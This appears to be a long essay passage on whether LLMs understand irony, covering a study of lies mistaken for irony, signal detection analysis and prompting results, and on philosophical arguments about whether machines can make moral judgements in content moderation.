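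The researchers recruited 340 Chinese-speaking adults, 300 of whom gave valid responses. Each person read 14 stories and answered five questions about each on a seven-point scale. The researchers put the same questions to nine LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, but asked for answers as probabilities. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there are ten sets of LLM results. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

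| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker believe that things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models did better than people on every question except the one about irony. This is odd, because the other four questions cover most of what a reader needs to know to answer that one.

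The models also gave high irony ratings after milder failures than people did. People's average rating rose gradually, from 0.09 after a triumph to 0.85 after a disaster. The models' average was already 0.38 when the performance went smoothly and the audience clapped politely. It rose to between 0.93 and 0.95 when one singer went off key, and stayed in that range for worse performances.

In the version that Guo and colleagues call the "explicit lie", Amy tells the director that the performance was superb, and the story adds that she doesn't want to be blamed. Both people and models should conclude from this that Amy wants the director to believe her. People's average rating for that conclusion rose from 0.25 in the original story to 0.75, and the models' rose from 0.14 to 0.91. The models therefore recognised the attempt to deceive more clearly than people did.

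Irony ratings should fall once a reader sees that Amy is lying, but they fell much less for the models than for people. The researchers measured the changes in log-odds, which for a rating *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A given change in log-odds moves a rating most when it is around 0.5 and least when it is near 0 or 1. People's ratings fell by 2.21, enough to take a rating of 0.80 down to about 0.30. The models' ratings fell by about 0.83, enough to take a rating of 0.94, roughly their usual rating for a bad performance, down to about 0.87. On average, then, the models still rated a plain lie as very probably ironic.

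Guo and colleagues use the term "intent-irony decoupling" because the models work out what the speaker intends but don't use it when they judge irony. The researchers conclude that the models react to a conflict between the remark and the situation, and simulate the results of understanding irony without the mental processes people use to understand it.

### Telling irony apart and being ready to call it

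A judge can do badly on a yes-or-no test because it is poor at telling the two kinds of case apart, or because it tells them apart well but says "yes" too readily. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may have an excellent sensor but too sensitive a setting. Signal detection theory measures these two problems separately.

The theory supposes that every remark gives the judge an impression of how ironic it is. Impressions from non-ironic remarks form one bell curve, and those from ironic remarks form another, higher up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, *d*′. The judge says "ironic" whenever an impression exceeds some threshold. The criterion, *c*, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a negative one means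 that the judge calls remarks ironic readily. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

hit rate = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*), and false alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*).

People had a sensitivity of 1.42 and a criterion of −0.41. They therefore called Φ(0.71 + 0.41), or 87%, of ironic remarks ironic (the hit rate) and Φ(−0.71 + 0.41), or 38%, of other remarks ironic (the false alarm rate).

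Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher sensitivity (2.07) and a far more lenient criterion (−1.46). The table compares its actual results with those the theory predicts at a neutral criterion. The researchers counted 80 of the 140 stories as ironic and 60 as not, and the last column uses that mix.

| Judge | Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.41 | 87% | 38% | 76% |
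| People, if neutral | 0 | 76% | 24% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.46 | 99% | 67% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, if neutral | 0 | 85% | 15% | 85% |

(The first row implies slightly more correct answers than the 74.6% that Guo and colleagues report.)

Gemini missed almost no irony, but it also called two-thirds of the 60 non-ironic remarks ironic. These mistakes lowered its score more than its extra hits raised it, so it scored below people despite being better at telling ironic remarks from non-ironic ones. With the same sensitivity but a middle threshold for calling a remark ironic, it would have scored 85%, well above the human result.

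A badly placed threshold can also hide what a model has inferred. In one story from a test of social blunders by Strachan and colleagues, a visitor calls a friend's curtains horrible, not realising that they are new. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that this wasn't clear from the story, which counted as wrong. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that the visitor knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. GPT-4's threshold was too strict and Gemini's too lenient, but both raw scores understate how well the models could tell the cases apart. A bias can also raise a model's score. Llama 2 outscored people on the original blunder test, apparently because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant regardless of what happened in the story.

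Gemini's sensitivity of 2.07 is less reliable than it looks. The published values imply that Gemini recognised all 80 ironic remarks. A perfect hit rate makes sensitivity infinite, so researchers usually lower the rate slightly before calculating sensitivity, here apparently to 79.5 out of 80. Grok 4 recognised 79 with the same false alarm rate and scored 1.81, so the difference between the two models comes from one story. The human figure is probably too low, because Guo and colleagues pooled the answers of 300 people. Some of them must have been readier than others to call a remark ironic, and pooling judges with different thresholds tends to make them look less sensitive than they are individually. Still, every model scored above the human figure, the lowest at 1.62.

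### Whether a different threshold would be enough

The 85% in the table is calculated on the assumption that the non-ironic remarks form a single bell curve. They probably don't in this test, because they come in two very different kinds.

Judging by the number of items in the answer key, the versions counted as not ironic must be the two in which things went well, the two in which Amy speaks to Bob and the two in which she lies to the director. Ten stories in these six versions make 60 items. Gemini's false alarm rate of 67% amounts to 40 of the 60, which is exactly the number involving Bob, the director or their equivalents in the other stories. If these were the ones it got wrong, Gemini judged every sincere remark correctly and called every deceptive one ironic.

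In that case, moving the threshold would help only if Gemini rated deceptive remarks lower than ironic ones. If it rated them all alike, no threshold could raise its score above 71%, because any threshold high enough to exclude the lies would also exclude the irony. On average, the models did rate explicit lies a little lower than ironic remarks, at roughly 0.87 compared with 0.94. A threshold of 0.9 might therefore separate many of the lies from the irony, or very few if the ratings for individual stories varied widely. The models gave their answers in hundredths, so researchers could check this by calculating the hit and false alarm rates at every threshold, but the published table has only one pair of rates per model.

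Shifting the threshold would thus recover some of the lost score, but probably less than the theory predicts. The lies provide information that *d*′ and *c* can't, because misreading a sincere boast and misreading a cunning lie count as the same kind of mistake in both measures.

### What the models may have meant by "irony"

The models may have used the word "ironic" more loosely than the researchers did. People call many things ironic that aren't verbal irony, such as a fire at a fire station. Van Hee and colleagues put such situations in a separate category, which contained 401 of the 2,396 ironic tweets in their collection. In this everyday sense, a singer who has just sung terribly and tells her employer that the show was superb is also in a rather ironic situation. LLMs learn the word from text in which people use it in all these ways.

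The prompt did little to rule this out. It asked for the probability that the remark was irony or sarcasm but defined neither. It also told the models to keep the irony rating consistent with their answers about belief and intention if a speaker's words and true attitude differed. A careful reader might take this to mean that lies should get low ratings. But a model could also take it to mean that any gap between words and attitude, including the gap in every lie, is a sign of irony.

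The models' other answers support this explanation. On the other four questions, nearly all the models had positive criteria in Guo and colleagues' table, which means that they were reluctant to say "yes", usually more so than people. Guo and colleagues write the opposite, that the models' readiness to say "yes" extended to these questions. (A few of the sensitivities in the table are plainly miscalculated, including one near zero for a model with about half the possible hits and no false alarms, but those for irony are not.) If training had given the models a general habit of agreeing, they should have said "yes" too readily on every question, but they over-applied only one word.

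The models' answers also contained the information needed to judge irony better. In the researchers' answer key, a remark seems to be ironic exactly when the speaker does not want the listener to believe it. A simple program could therefore ignore a model's irony rating and reverse its answer about whether the speaker wants to be believed. This would give the right verdict on irony 83.6% of the time on average, compared with 68.9% for the models' own verdicts and 74.6% for people's.

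That calculation supports part of Guo and colleagues' conclusion and counts against the rest. It confirms that the models didn't make full use of what they had inferred about the speaker when they rated irony. But a system that correctly infers that Amy is trying to deceive the director but not Cathy has grasped the main difference between the two remarks. If it then calls both remarks ironic, it has made a mistake about irony, though perhaps only about what the word means. To show that it merely simulates comprehension, one would need evidence that it still fails after being told that lies don't count as irony. A later section discusses whether detecting conflicts could ever amount to understanding.

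The looser sense of "irony" doesn't explain all of the models' ratings. When the opera went smoothly and Amy called it superb, she was at most exaggerating, yet the models gave her remark an average irony rating of 0.38. This suggests that they gave too much weight to the small mismatch between her praise and the polite applause. It is the best evidence in the study that the models crudely detect conflict between a remark and its context. In one respect it is better evidence than their ratings of the lies, because no ordinary meaning of "irony" covers a pleased singer overstating her success.

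Two other arguments in the paper are weak. Guo and colleagues say that the models rely on superficial clues, but quotation marks raised people's irony ratings significantly more than the models'. They also infer that the models don't process irony as an echo, which is how one of the main philosophical accounts describes it, because the models' ratings hardly changed when Cathy predicted a superb performance in advance. However, the models had already rated the story without the prediction at around 0.94, so adding the prediction could hardly have raised their ratings further. The researchers themselves give this explanation for the weak effect of quotation marks.

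Mistaking lies for irony is a practical problem for moderators, whatever causes it. A system that treats any sign of insincerity as irony may excuse the man with the winking emoji from the previous section, who tells critics that his calls for deportation are jokes. It might also correctly leave up the "two buttons" comment, as the Oversight Board's majority would want, but the same method would protect extremists as well as satirists. Operators of such a system would do better to ask what the writer wants readers to believe than whether the post is ironic.

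The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They ran it in Chinese, on text alone, with only ten basic stories. The remark is favourable in all ten, so the test includes no ironic praise disguised as criticism, and little deadpan or affectionate irony. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones could do better on the lies without becoming more sensitive to irony, just by using the word more strictly.

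### Results that seem to conflict

Other researchers have found models as good as people at recognising sarcasm. For *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy wrote 56 stories, each in two versions that end with the same remark. Changing a single word earlier in the story, such as "slowly" to "quickly", was often enough to make a sarcastic remark sincere. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.3% of the questions about sarcasm correctly, compared with 91.5% for people and 84.8% for the older GPT-4. Tamás and colleagues decline to conclude that o3 is better than people, because they tested only a small group, none of them native speakers.

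This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' findings, though it seems to contradict them. The final remarks in the 56 stories are either sarcastic or sincere, so a model's score doesn't suffer if it can't tell a lie from irony. If Gemini's false alarms in the other experiment all came from deceptive remarks, it got every remaining story right and did better than o3. The researchers also found that GPT-4 did worse on questions with a fixed set of answers (84.8%) than on open ones (89.3%), which may partly explain why it failed Yakura's multiple-choice test.

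Wen and Tian (2025), in *Understanding ironic utterances*, found that ChatGPT-4o and people both answered every question about situational and visual irony correctly, but that verbal irony caused difficulty. They report that the model relied mainly on whether the speaker was being truthful and on the relationship between the people involved. Untruthfulness helps distinguish irony from a sincere remark but is little help in distinguishing it from a lie, so their finding fits the results on the opera singers.

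Better evidence about inferring intentions comes from the Strange Stories, a set of short tales that psychologists use to test theory of mind. In one, soldiers who expect a prisoner to lie ask him where his army's tanks are. He truthfully says they are in the mountains, so that the soldiers will look by the sea. To explain his answer, a reader has to work out what he thinks the soldiers will think, and the hardest cases of irony require the same kind of inference. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, gave stories of this kind, along with others about animals and physical events, to five LLMs and 30 university students.

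Babarczy and colleagues also rewrote the stories. In one set they removed repeated hints and explicit references to what characters think, and in another they added irrelevant facts, for instance that the prisoner had concussion. GPT-4o matched the students overall, and neither change lowered its scores significantly. The students did worse when the stories contained distractions. Removing the hints lowered the scores of three smaller models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3, much more than the students' scores, which suggests that these models depended on the hints and GPT-4o did not. But the original stories have been in print for decades and the rewritten ones kept their plots, so GPT-4o may have recognised some of them. The researchers give no separate score for irony, and their study is relevant to it only because it tests the ability to infer what people think.

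Research into models' internal workings gives some support to the idea that they look for conflicts. In a false-belief story, a character leaves the room, somebody moves an object, and the reader has to say where the character will look for it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how two models solve such stories, focusing on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It studies attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. One group of heads, in the middle layers, tracked whether a representation differed from the present state of the world, and another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph rather than a belief.

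If models handle irony similarly, the first step would respond the same way to an ironic remark and a lie, because both diverge from the facts, and something else would have to tell them apart. This matches what Guo and colleagues observed, though Sahin and colleagues studied false beliefs in fairly small models, and larger ones may work differently. A general mechanism isn't necessarily a defect, since people may also use one ability to keep track of both outdated photographs and friends' mistaken beliefs.

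Results also depend on the test material. Mahato et al. (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, report that models detected machine-generated sarcasm with near-perfect accuracy but did no better than random guessing on real human speech. They argue that the models had learned to spot statistical regularities of generated text instead of sarcasm. Psychologists' stories don't have that flaw, but they state every relevant fact in a few sentences, which people on social media seldom do. High scores on such stories are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a stranger's post that comes with no explanation.

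Results can also depend on whose labels count as correct. In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, Jang and Frassinelli (2025) found that generative models did better when scored against speakers' own labels than against observers' labels. Older BERT-type models did not show this pattern.

### What prompts can change

An operator can't alter a commercial model's weights, but can change the prompt. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, tried several kinds of prompt on the SemEval-2018 tweets. With a plain question, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash called almost everything ironic and recognised only 6% of the non-ironic tweets. When asked to reason step by step, it recognised 38% of them, but still wrongly called the rest ironic. Its F1 score, averaged over both classes, rose by 46% to 0.60.

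OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the same instruction than without it. In one tweet, a basketball fan wrote that it was "kind of amazing" that Denver had obtained two players in exchange for one. The model correctly called the tweet sincere without reasoning. When it reasoned, it argued that "kind of amazing" might point to a gap between what people had expected and what Denver got, and decided that the tweet was ironic. A model that looks for a mismatch will usually find one, so reasoning can support a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Worked examples raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score by 4% to 0.76, though this could have been chance. *SarcasmBench* had also found that examples helped more than step-by-step reasoning.

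Models can also miss irony. *Robust Dual-Signal Fusion* (Bhattacharjee and Bhaumik, 2026) starts from the observation that LLMs tend to take words literally, as GPT-4 did with the overgrown garden. The paper's method, which condenses the model's reasoning and combines it with a second signal, reached 78.1% on a set of tweets, about as good as a smaller model trained for the task. Findings may differ partly because of the material, since readers of a story are told that the opera was a disaster, whereas a tweet such as "great service today" often gives no hint of what happened. But Gemini 1.5 Flash saw too much irony in tweets as well, so the choice of model also matters.

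Two recent papers compare more elaborate methods on the SemEval-2018 tweets. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for both its own system and the prompts it was compared with. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini. "Chain of contradiction" prompts the model to reason about contradictions in the text, and the two "cues" methods have it gather and combine several signs of sarcasm. CAF-I is an earlier system in which several LLM agents interpret the text from different angles. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

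| Method | Comparison using GPT-4o | Comparison using GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 64.0 | 69.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.1 | not tested |
| Chain of contradiction | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Graph of cues | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Bagging of cues | 64.9 | 69.9 |
| CAF-I | 80.7 | 65.7 |
| The researchers' own system | 86.3 | 71.4 |

In the contest's official test, 60% of the tweets were not ironic, so a program that always answered "not ironic" would get 60% right. GPT-4o did worse than that when it reasoned step by step. When asked a plain question, it did only slightly better than 60%, short of the 73.5% scored by the program that won the contest in 2018. This may be because short tweets often leave out the situation, and because the labels reflect how three students applied one set of guidelines. A poor grasp of intentions is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4o handles the Strange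 Stories well.

The success of the system built by Zhou and colleagues supports this. For each new tweet, it finds three similar sarcastic tweets and three similar sincere ones, all labelled by people, and has GPT-4o explain those labels before it judges the new tweet. The system then uses separate prompts to examine the tweet's literal meaning, its rhetoric and its fit with general knowledge, and a final prompt to weigh the findings. Without the labelled tweets, it scored 80.9% instead of 86.3%. The system may learn something about sarcasm from these examples, but they also show what these particular annotators called sarcastic, which may be useful only for this test.

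The two results for CAF-I differ by 15 points on nominally the same collection of tweets, which is more than most of the improvements either paper reports. Inoshita and Mizuno split the tweets into training and test sets differently and ran every method on a smaller model, and either change could have affected the score. A claim that one method beats another by two or three points on these tweets therefore deserves little confidence, especially if different researchers ran the two methods or the conditions differed.

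Inoshita and Mizuno's system is still interesting for how it handles the problem that the lies exposed. One prompt has a model rate how favourable the words are when taken literally, from −1 to 1. Others have it describe a likely situation and rate how people would normally feel about it. For "I love waking up with migraines", the ratings might be 0.9 and −0.8, and the difference between them, 1.7, is the mismatch. The researchers point out that a large mismatch may also come from exaggeration, humour or deception, so they use a separate prompt to estimate whether the speaker intends sarcasm. A simple statistical formula then combines the scores, with a threshold chosen to suit the data. When the researchers removed the intention score, accuracy fell substantially on all three of their collections, and by more than when they removed the size of the mismatch.

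## What a moral judgement is, and whether a machine can make one

A system that correctly identifies whom a post mocks still has to judge the mockery. Suppose a man films a teenage boy stammering through a reading at his grandmother's funeral and posts the clip online with the caption "Somebody press play". The post has no irony to interpret, and a moderation system outputs "This post is cruel."

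If "cruel" is meant as a moral judgement, it condemns the post regardless of the rules or what most people think. But the word also describes, and someone could use it only to record that the poster made fun of a person in distress, as a vet might record that a dog bites.

A moral judgement can also be mistaken. The moderator who found the "two buttons" comment cruel and insensitive may have condemned it sincerely, but on the Oversight Board majority's reading had misunderstood it. How often a machine is right or wrong therefore doesn't prove whether it can make moral judgements, because that depends on what a moral judgement is.

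### Beliefs, attitudes and motives

Cognitivists think that someone who says the funeral post is cruel is expressing a belief, which is true or false in the same way as the belief that the boy is fifteen. Non-cognitivists think the person is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that, on the non-cognitivist view, moral statements aren't meant to describe anything, so they can't be true or false in any substantial sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* distinguishes beliefs from attitudes by their "direction of fit". Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge but finds none should change the belief, whereas someone who wants milk there should change what is in the fridge.

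Cognitivists needn't think that any moral belief is true. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that when we make moral judgements, we claim to detect objective values that would guide and move anyone who knew of them, but that no such values exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) compares moral talk, on this view, to talk about unicorns, in which people express real beliefs that are all mistaken. If this "error theory" is right, a machine that shared our moral beliefs would be mistaken too.

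Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgements have to motivate. A woman who thinks she ought to keep a promise normally feels some pull towards keeping it, and if she decides that helping an injured stranger matters more, the pull normally shifts too. Internalists say that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, while externalists say that it usually does but needn't. According to *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, internalists point to people who use moral language without being moved at all, and expect us to doubt that they really judge anything wrong. Externalists reply that we can imagine an amoralist, who makes moral judgements and doesn't care. They also use everyday examples, such as the psychopaths and people with depression that Bromwich (2013) mentions. A severely depressed man may know that he ought to ring his sick brother but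 feel no inclination to do it.

The dispute has lasted partly because three attractive claims conflict: moral judgements are beliefs, they necessarily motivate, and no belief motivates anyone without a desire. The last is called the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. Non-cognitivists reject the first claim, and externalists reject the second (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). Other philosophers reject the Humean theory and think that some beliefs can motivate people by themselves.

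Each position sets a different test for the moderation system. A cognitivist who is also an externalist asks whether the system has something that works as a belief that the post is wrong, for instance by supporting further conclusions and changing when the facts change. An internalist also asks whether this state disposes the system to act. Deleting the post isn't enough to show this, since a rule that automatically deletes labelled posts is hardly a motive. It would be better evidence if the system called the clip cruel and then declined to write a funnier caption for it.

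For a non-cognitivist, the system would need to disapprove of the post to judge it wrong. If disapproval is a feeling, a machine without feelings can't have it. If it is whatever state leads someone to discourage, criticise and avoid a thing, researchers could look for such a state in a machine.

### Questioning the rule

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Jacob Sparks argues that people who discuss "moral machines" often miss what is distinctive about moral judgement.

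1. To judge the post morally is to claim more than that it breaks a rule or scores badly on some measure.
2. Anyone who makes such a claim must be able to ask, of any rule or goal they follow, whether following it is right.
3. A system that only predicts people's verdicts, or pursues a fixed reward, can't ask this about its own goal.
4. So when such a system calls the post cruel, it doesn't make a moral judgement.

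Sparks supports the opening premise with the example of a promise. An act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" can't just mean "keeps a promise", since people sometimes ought to break one. The same applies to general moral theories. Sparks thinks that someone who treated every moral question as a question about maximising happiness, and could never wonder whether maximising happiness was right, would not be making moral judgements, even if the theory were correct. They would lack what he calls reflective distance, the ability to step back from what one is inclined to do and ask whether it would be good.

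He thinks that letting a machine learn its goal doesn't solve the problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out unsure what people want and find out by watching them, which avoids the fate of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. But people can want terrible things, so even a machine that was certain what they wanted would still need a way to decide whether to give it to them. If every user of a platform enjoyed the funeral clip, a machine that had learned their preferences perfectly would have no basis for objecting to it. Sparks, however, thinks that evil preferences should count for nothing, no matter how many people share them.

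The weakest premise is the one about what a trained system can't question. A current LLM can apply Facebook's old rule that permitted denial of the Armenian genocide and, if an operator asks, argue competently that the rule is bad. A history of reward also doesn't determine what a system can question, since natural selection favoured people who had children, and people can still ask whether they ought to have any.

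Sparks wants more than a well-written argument, because the answers to such questions are supposed to affect what the questioner does. An LLM that criticises the rule and then keeps applying it resembles a clerk who calls a regulation shameful while stamping the form. But the clerk has surely made a moral judgement, and his failing is that he doesn't act on it. An externalist can say the same of the machine, if its criticism expresses a belief at all. One sign of belief would be if the system raised the same objection unprompted and stuck to it when the operator rephrased the question. Sparks would probably welcome such tests, since he sees no reason to think that machines with reflective distance are impossible.

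### Feeling and valuing

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that behave exactly as morally responsible people do but have no experiences. They give to charity and apologise for their mistakes, yet feel neither sympathy nor guilt. A moral agent is a being that acts for moral reasons and answers for what it does. Véliz argues that these creatures wouldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms aren't either. Her argument is about agency, but it extends to judgement.

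1. To judge that the post is cruel, one must see the boy's humiliation as a reason against it.
2. Only a being that values something can see anything as a moral reason.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. The moderation system feels nothing.
5. So the system doesn't judge that the post is cruel.

Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She says the strain on the person's arms is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because the robot wants nothing and has no idea what aching arms are like. What its makers call its values are at most items on a list, each with a number for its importance. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms feel.

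She adds that instructions are a poor substitute for concern. A programmer who wants a robot not to hurt people might tell it never to make anyone cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination but can't foresee every case. This worry applies more to hand-written rules than to LLMs, which can tell a vaccination from an assault without an explicit exception. But LLMs may still go wrong in unfamiliar cases.

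Externalists can accept much of this and still hold that someone can judge without caring, even if nobody acts well without it. Psychopaths are the usual test case. Véliz thinks they know what other people consider wrong and can report it, but have no moral convictions. An externalist would say that a psychopath who calls the funeral clip cruel may believe it and still not care. One way to decide between these descriptions is to see whether the psychopath ever disagrees with everyone else about a case and can defend the disagreement, because someone who does that isn't merely reporting what others think. The same test could apply to a machine.

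Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, directly disputes the premise that valuing requires feeling, pointing out that many desires don't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. On a widely held account, this is a desire because it combines with her beliefs to produce action. If that account is right, a being without feelings could want other people to be well off, and could help a stranger because it believed that helping was right.

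Semler makes a similar case about the concept of pain. We think about other people's pain without feeling it. We know that the person wants it to stop, that it affects how they behave, and that causing it is normally wrong. A being that had never felt pain could know all this too. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody knows what an octopus's suffering is like.

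Véliz can answer the octopus example, because she claims only that people must have felt some pain to understand it, not a particular kind, and everyone who worries about octopuses has felt pain. Semler doubts that a little experience is enough, since having been sad doesn't enable anyone to understand severe depression. She concedes, though, that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that her case is partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also doesn't say that present AI systems qualify as moral agents. Still, she shows that the premise about feeling needs more defence than Véliz gives it, particularly if the question is whether a machine can judge a post and not whether anyone should blame the machine.

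Véliz worries most about blame. She argues that if people start to treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and companies behind them will escape responsibility for the harm they do. That is a good reason not to let a company blame its software, but it isn't evidence about what the software can judge.

### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He thinks such debates pay too much attention to machines and too little to ethics, and begins with a story. Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam can't decide, so he consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

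Sparrow expects readers to find Adam shallow, though nobody would think it shallow to use an app to calculate mortgage interest or to trust a good mechanic about a noisy engine. He attributes the difference to the personal element in ethics, and from this he argues against moral machines.

1. A moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it, so no one else can take it over as an accountant takes over a sum.
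2. A moral claim has authority partly because of the life of the person who makes it, and because that person could feel remorse for being wrong.
3. A machine has no such life, and no face or body in which others could tell real remorse from a pretence.
4. So a machine has no moral problems of its own, and its moral claims have no authority.
5. So a machine that calls the post cruel is only imitating a moral judgement.

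The premise about authority is plausible in ordinary life. If a woman who stammered all through school quietly says that the clip is cruel, people may think again. They may not if the same words come from someone who condemns a new post every hour. Sparrow observes that a sentiment can be profound when an admirable person expresses it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies by changing the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate, time is short, and he has considered tossing a coin. Although nobody knows his father better than he does, Hal knows Adam better than anyone, so he asks it what he should do given his own values. He remains responsible for the decision, and he no longer seems shallow. Gogoshin also argues that a person might read a message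 on a tea towel, know nothing about who wrote it, and decide to take it seriously. Remorse may be how human beings learn to care about right and wrong, but a machine might detect what matters morally and respond to it in some other way.

These replies show that a machine's moral advice can be worth having, but they don't yet show that the machine judges. Advice can be wise even if its source has judged nothing, like a message on a tea towel. Hal predicts which choice would best fit Adam's values, and Gogoshin grants that Hal may have no values of its own.

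A more effective objection is that moderation differs from Adam's predicament. The decision he hands over is his because the man in the coma is his father. A reviewer of the funeral clip has no such tie to anyone in it, and how cruel the clip is doesn't depend on who reviews it. People judge strangers morally all the time, including strangers who died centuries ago, and nobody thinks they have taken over someone else's problem. The user who posted the "two buttons" comment was closer to Adam's position. Whether to risk hurting Armenian readers to mock their persecutors was that user's own problem, and leaving it to an app would have been a little like what Adam did.

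Sparrow could answer that condemning someone is also an act. A human reviewer who removes a post has to decide whether to do so and may later regret it. But this applies to the removal, and the reviewer could reach the same view of the clip without having the power to remove it.

Lacking authority is also different from failing to judge. The person who condemns a post every hour makes moral judgements, but not ones that deserve much attention. Sparrow's best answer is that such a person could at least have been wise, whereas nothing could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. But we often recognise wisdom in writing, without a face or a voice, by how well an author handles one hard case after another. Sparrow might say that we assume a human life behind the writing, but it isn't obvious that this assumption fully explains how we recognise wisdom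 there.

### Answering for the verdict

Sparrow later developed a different argument with Gene Flenady, based on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. In Brandom's theory, people who make a claim describe something and also commit themselves to giving reasons if challenged and to accepting what follows from the claim. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) conclude that machines make no claims at all. Their reasoning applies to the funeral clip as follows.

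1. To judge that the post is cruel is to take on a commitment.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So the machine's output isn't a judgement.

Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room, says the house is on fire and shows no sign of leaving. The child says the words without understanding what they commit a speaker to. If a system called the clip cruel and a minute later helped another user make a nastier one, we would have reason to suspect the same of it.

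He also discusses a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, much as one can read the temperature off a thermometer, but the parrot isn't committed to the claim that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. Sparrow and Flenady think that the outputs of AI are like the squawks. They acknowledge that ChatGPT can often say what follows if something is red, but they say it can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and an LLM moderator can give reasons for a verdict and withdraw it when a user points out a mistake. So the argument rests mainly on responsibility.

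Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why nobody can hold a machine responsible again involves remorse and expressive bodies. They say readers needn't accept it as long as they agree on other grounds that machines aren't moral agents. This makes their argument easier to accept, but it then depends on other arguments that machines aren't moral agents. If Semler is right that a machine without consciousness could be morally responsible, such a machine could take on commitments and so could judge.

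One practical reply is that a company can answer for its machine's verdicts. Facebook had to answer to the Oversight Board for removing the "two buttons" comment, and would have had to even if software had made the decision. Sparrow and Flenady accept this kind of solution. They say a person can "vouch" for a machine, which turns its output into a claim that somebody stands behind. The person needn't be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it for a while and found it reliable.

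That makes someone answerable for the verdict, but it makes the company the judge and the machine its instrument. Even the company's judgement is rather limited, because in most cases nobody who works there has seen the funeral clip. The company vouches only that posts its system labels cruel are generally cruel. No person judges this particular post to be cruel until someone looks at the clip, perhaps when the poster appeals. Sparrow and Flenady add that a community can always withdraw its trust in a machine, and that people should be able to question what others use its outputs for as well as how accurate they are. Their example is software that sends the police into neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily.

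The argument applies to factual judgements as well as moral ones. If it succeeds, a machine can't judge that copper conducts electricity either. It therefore gives platforms no special reason to distrust a machine's output about cruelty, provided that someone competent has checked the machine's record and will take responsibility for it.

### Functionally moral systems

All four arguments are compatible with a machine treating posts much as a decent person would. A functionally moral system reliably detects morally relevant features and responds to them appropriately, whether or not it is a full moral agent. Such a system would object to the funeral clip. It would change its verdict if told that the boy had posted the clip himself to joke about his stammer, but not if told only that he was Welsh.

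There is some evidence that LLMs have internal states suited to moral judgement. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for representations of moral concepts inside models. To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers altered them while the models were running and measured how the models' moral judgements changed. The paper concludes that the models have structured moral concepts and don't merely mimic moral language. This supports the claim that something in the models responds to moral features. It is weaker evidence that the models value anything, because a representation of what people call harmful could affect the output in the same way.

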